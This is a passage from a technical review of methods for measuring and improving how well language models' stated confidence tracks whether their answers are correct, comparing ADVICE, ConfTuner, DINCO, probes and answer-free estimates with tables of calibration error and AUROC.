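Seo and colleagues then trained models to make their confidence depend on the answer. From 4,000 TriviaQA questions, they kept those that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. This left one or two thousand pairs per model. With μ₊ and μ₋ as the average stated confidence in the correct and the wrong answer, the confidence part of the training loss is

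$$\max(0,\,0.6-\mathrm{JSD}) + \max\big(0,\,1-(\mu_+-\mu_-)\big) + \big|1-(\mu_++\mu_-)\big|$$

The first term pushes the two distributions apart, regardless of which answer gets the higher confidence. The second term favours higher confidence in the correct answer. The third penalises high confidence in both answers. If the model gives them 0.9 and 0.8, the second term is 0.9 and the third is 0.7. A fourth term, the ordinary language-modelling loss on the correct answer, preserves the model's ability to answer questions.

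The following results are for TriviaQA. ConfTuner, a rival method, trains stated confidence directly against correctness with a version of the Brier score.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | ADVICE | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Calibration error | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| | AUROC | 0.562 | 0.770 | 0.663 |
| Mistral 7B | Calibration error | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.081 |
| | AUROC | 0.516 | 0.747 | 0.803 |
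| Gemma 2 9B | Calibration error | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| | AUROC | 0.527 | 0.774 | 0.827 |

The untrained AUROCs are barely above chance, so the original numbers were hardly better at ranking questions than at ranking answers. Simply telling Llama to consider its own answer raised the AUROC only to 0.597.

ADVICE is a large improvement, but ConfTuner has lower calibration error on all three models and higher AUROC on two. On MMLU and LogiQA, which neither method was trained on, ADVICE does better more often than ConfTuner. Seo and colleagues count 19 wins in 24 comparisons, though their table shows 16. ConfTuner still has higher AUROC on both datasets for Mistral and Gemma.

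ADVICE changed how the models use the answer. Replacing the answer with meaningless padding left the untrained models highly confident but made the trained ones much less so. However, the training doesn't always improve calibration. Gemma answered over 90% of the SciQ questions correctly, so its usually high stated confidence was already well calibrated. Training raised its calibration error on SciQ from 0.049 to 0.142, even though its AUROC rose from 0.503 to 0.726.

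The choice of training pairs also allows a shortcut, because every correct answer in them is the model's greedy answer and every wrong one is an alternative it sampled. A model could reduce the loss by learning to assign high confidence to its greedy answer and low confidence to any other. Its confidence would then depend strongly on the answer, but it would still be fully confident that Istanbul is the capital of Turkey if that were its greedy answer.

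### The same answer from another source

Confidence can also change when the answer stays the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.2 and six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models received each of the four options to MMLU questions either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, and were then asked for a confidence level. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

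| Form of confidence | Confidence, open models | Calibration error, open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | Calibration error, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +0.158 | +0.098 | +0.076 | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +0.181 | +0.179 | +0.112 | +0.087 |
| Words, "very low" to "very high" | +0.268 | +0.261 | +0.222 | +0.113 |

The size of the effect varies a lot between models. For confidence expressed in words, it was 0.025 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.461 for Qwen3 30B.

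Some extra confidence would be reasonable if the model had produced the answer itself, since a model tends to produce answers to which it assigns high probability. But in this test the experimenters inserted all four options, including ones the model would never have chosen. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one request for a percentage and "the answer" in the other, so the effect may not come entirely from the change of speaker.

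Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This improved calibration, but three of the four options for each question are wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would improve it too. They report no AUROC, and their plots show heavy overlap between confidence in correct and incorrect answers. Presenting the answer as the user's therefore seems to correct the model's overall confidence more than its judgement of particular answers.

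Only one option can be correct, so the four confidence values should add up to 100%. Their sum averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the form of confidence, when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

### Comparing an answer with its rivals

Totals above 100% suggest a correction, which is to divide the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in that answer and its rivals. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, do this in a method called DINCO. The model generates rival answers and rates each one in a separate prompt, so that it can't simply make the numbers add up. The normalised confidence is

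$$C_{\text{norm}}(x,s) = \frac{C(x,s)}{\max\left(1,\; C(x,s)+\sum_r w_r\,C(x,r)\right)}$$

where the sum runs over the rivals *r*. An entailment model sets the weights *w*ᵣ, which are lower for a rival that repeats another or doesn't contradict the answer *s*.

If the model gives Canberra a confidence of 0.9, Sydney 0.8 and Melbourne 0.3, the total is 2.0, and dividing by it lowers the confidence in Canberra to 0.45. If the model gives Sydney and Melbourne 0.05 each, the total is 1.0 and the confidence in Canberra stays at 0.9. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute high totals to what they call suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it is in the prompt when the model has little information about it. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the total confidence across ten answers was higher on average when the model's own answer was wrong.

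DINCO averages the normalised confidence with the share of samples that agree with the answer. The main experiments used P(True) as the confidence in each answer. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult for leading models.

| Score | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: calibration error | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
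| P(True), normalised | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Share of agreeing samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| Sequence probability | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 |

Normalisation helps both calibration and ranking, but on SimpleQA sequence probability has a slightly higher AUROC than DINCO. When the researchers used only numbers GPT-4.1 stated in its text, without token probabilities, DINCO's AUROC fell to 0.605, well below that of sample agreement alone. Users of a commercial model that hides its token probabilities would therefore do better to rank answers by sample agreement.

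Much of what normalisation adds in DINCO is at the question level, even though the method looks like a comparison between answers to the same question. Normalisation lowers confidence on questions where the model accepts many incompatible answers. If the same answers serve as one another's rivals, they share a divisor, so dividing by it can't change their order. Any ability to rank Canberra above Sydney must then come from the original confidence values or from the samples. The method also fails if the original values don't depend on the answer at all. A model that always gave 0.7 to an answer and to each of five distinct rivals would have a normalised confidence of one sixth on every question.

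Normalisation can expose a repeated error. If the model gives Istanbul a confidence of 1.0 but gives Ankara 0.9 when asked about it separately, the normalised confidence in Istanbul is 0.53. If the samples are unanimous, DINCO's average is 0.76, compared with 1.0 from sample agreement alone. If the model rejects Ankara, normalisation doesn't change the confidence in Istanbul.

### Predicting success from the question alone

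Some methods, such as P(IK), predict before a model answers whether it will be right. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's hidden activations at the last token of the question, then let it answer at temperature 0 and graded the result. Their probe averages the activations separately for questions answered correctly and incorrectly, and scores a new question by its position along the line between the two averages.

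The probe was trained on TriviaQA for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested on other datasets without retraining. One comparison method was a classifier trained on the same labels but given only an embedding of the question's text from a separate model. The other was the confidence the model stated before answering. The results are AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Confidence stated in advance |
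|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did better than the probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models, so the probe could mostly be predicting the difficulty of the question there. The probe did better on most of the other datasets, which suggests that the activations also contain information about what the particular model knows. The model's stated confidence reflects little of this information. The probe was almost useless on GSM8K, where success depends on a chain of reasoning that the model hasn't yet begun.

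Chen and colleagues' method, Internal Confidence, requires no training. It asks the model whether it can answer a question accurately and computes the probability of "Yes" at every layer and at each of the last tokens of the prompt. It then averages these probabilities, with most of the weight on the final layer and token. At the default setting, the last layer gets 72% of the weight and the one before it 27%, and the weights over tokens decrease in the same way.

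Average AUROC across TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K rose with model size, from 0.598 at 3.8 billion parameters to 0.642 at 8 billion and 0.671 at 14 billion. The method's main advantage is speed. On GSM8K, the largest model took 0.3 seconds per question and reached 0.668, while semantic entropy took 152 seconds and reached 0.600. Sequence probability took 25 seconds and reached 0.685 in Chen and colleagues' table, although they call their own result the best in this comparison. Elsewhere they concede that the method still lags behind scores computed from answers. An entropy computed from the question alone reached 0.664 on GSM8K, so asking the model about its own ability added almost nothing on that task.

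In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested answer-free confidence estimation, in which a model states its confidence without answering. They showed the model ten questions and asked how many it could answer correctly, and they used a separate prompt to collect the answers. The questions covered physics, chemistry and biology at three levels, with school and college questions from MMLU and the third level from GPQA. The cleanest comparison is with a prompt that asks the model to answer the ten questions first and then estimate how many it got right. The calibration errors below are averages over the nine combinations of subject and level.

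| Model | One question, answer and confidence together | Ten questions, after answering | Ten questions, without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.270 | 0.247 | 0.145 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.332 | 0.387 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4o | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.132 |

The paper reports a 58.4% reduction for GPT-4o relative to the first column, but the results for individual subjects give that figure for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 43% for GPT-4o.

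Leaving out the answers reduced overconfidence most on difficult questions. GPT-4o answered 36% of 100 SimpleQA questions correctly. Its average confidence was 78% after answering and 25% without answering. On easy questions, the method can make a model underconfident. For Llama on college biology, the calibration error was 0.014 with the ordinary prompt and 0.171 with this method. The estimate is also coarser than a question-level score, because all ten questions share one number.

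### What these predictions leave open

Good predictions from the question alone don't show that a model can judge its own answer. A teacher may predict that a pupil will fail a question without reading what the pupil wrote. In the experiments with probes and Internal Confidence, each question had only one answer, the greedy one, so a predictor could in principle be perfect without any information about that answer. The text classifier's predictions can't involve self-assessment, because it has no access to the model's internal state.

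The same problem affects results for confidence stated after an answer. Two of the studies used the same version of Mistral 7B on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.747 after ADVICE training and 0.803 after ConfTuner training. Without any answer, the probe reached 0.796 and the text classifier reached 0.846. The prompts and the selection of questions differed, so the exact order means little. But a question-level signal could produce an AUROC at least as high as that of the trained confidence.

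A within-question test would show whether the answer affects stated confidence. Seo and colleagues trained on pairs of answers to the same question, so this is the natural test for their method, but their main results don't include it.

### Whether dependence on the answer is enough

A score can also depend on the answer while ignoring the question. If a model says "yes" too readily, its "no" answers will be right more often than its "yes" answers, so a score based only on which word the model gave would predict correctness somewhat. That score would also pass the substitution test, because it changes whenever the answer does.

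Figures from Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, help show how well such a score could perform. They tested four models that answer questions about images, using 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each model on each of three benchmarks. When a correct answer was paired with an incorrect one, the two were identical strings in only 3% to 7% of pairs on GQA and VQAv2, but in 24% to 53% on POPE, where there are essentially two possible answers.

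AUROC compares each correct answer with each incorrect one, and a score based only on an answer's text must tie when the two texts are identical. If such pairs make up a share *v* of all pairs, the score's AUROC can't exceed 1 − *v*/2. For the InternVL model on POPE, *v* is 0.498 and the limit is 0.75. Seven confidence measures based on token probabilities or internal activations, rather than stated confidence, had a median AUROC of 0.779, so at least half of them must have used more than the text. On GQA the limit for the same model is 0.98, so the median of 0.797 doesn't rule out a large contribution from the text alone.

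The wording of the request also affects stated confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models about the same fixed answers with differently worded but equivalent prompts. The stated confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. These figures are rough because the study used only 100 questions.

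A fuller substitution test would therefore include changes that should leave confidence alone as well as changes that should move it.

| What changes | Example | Confidence should |
|---|---|---|
| The answer's meaning | "Canberra" becomes "Sydney" | fall |
| The answer's wording | "Canberra" becomes "It's Canberra" | stay the same |
| The apparent source | The model's reply becomes the user's suggestion | stay the same, unless the source is evidence |
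| The question | "Sydney" as Australia's capital becomes "Sydney" as its largest city | rise |

The test must also check the direction of the change, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't measure it. A model that stated high confidence in "Sydney" 90% of the time and in "Canberra" 10% of the time would have a divergence of 0.37, the same as a model with those percentages correctly reversed.
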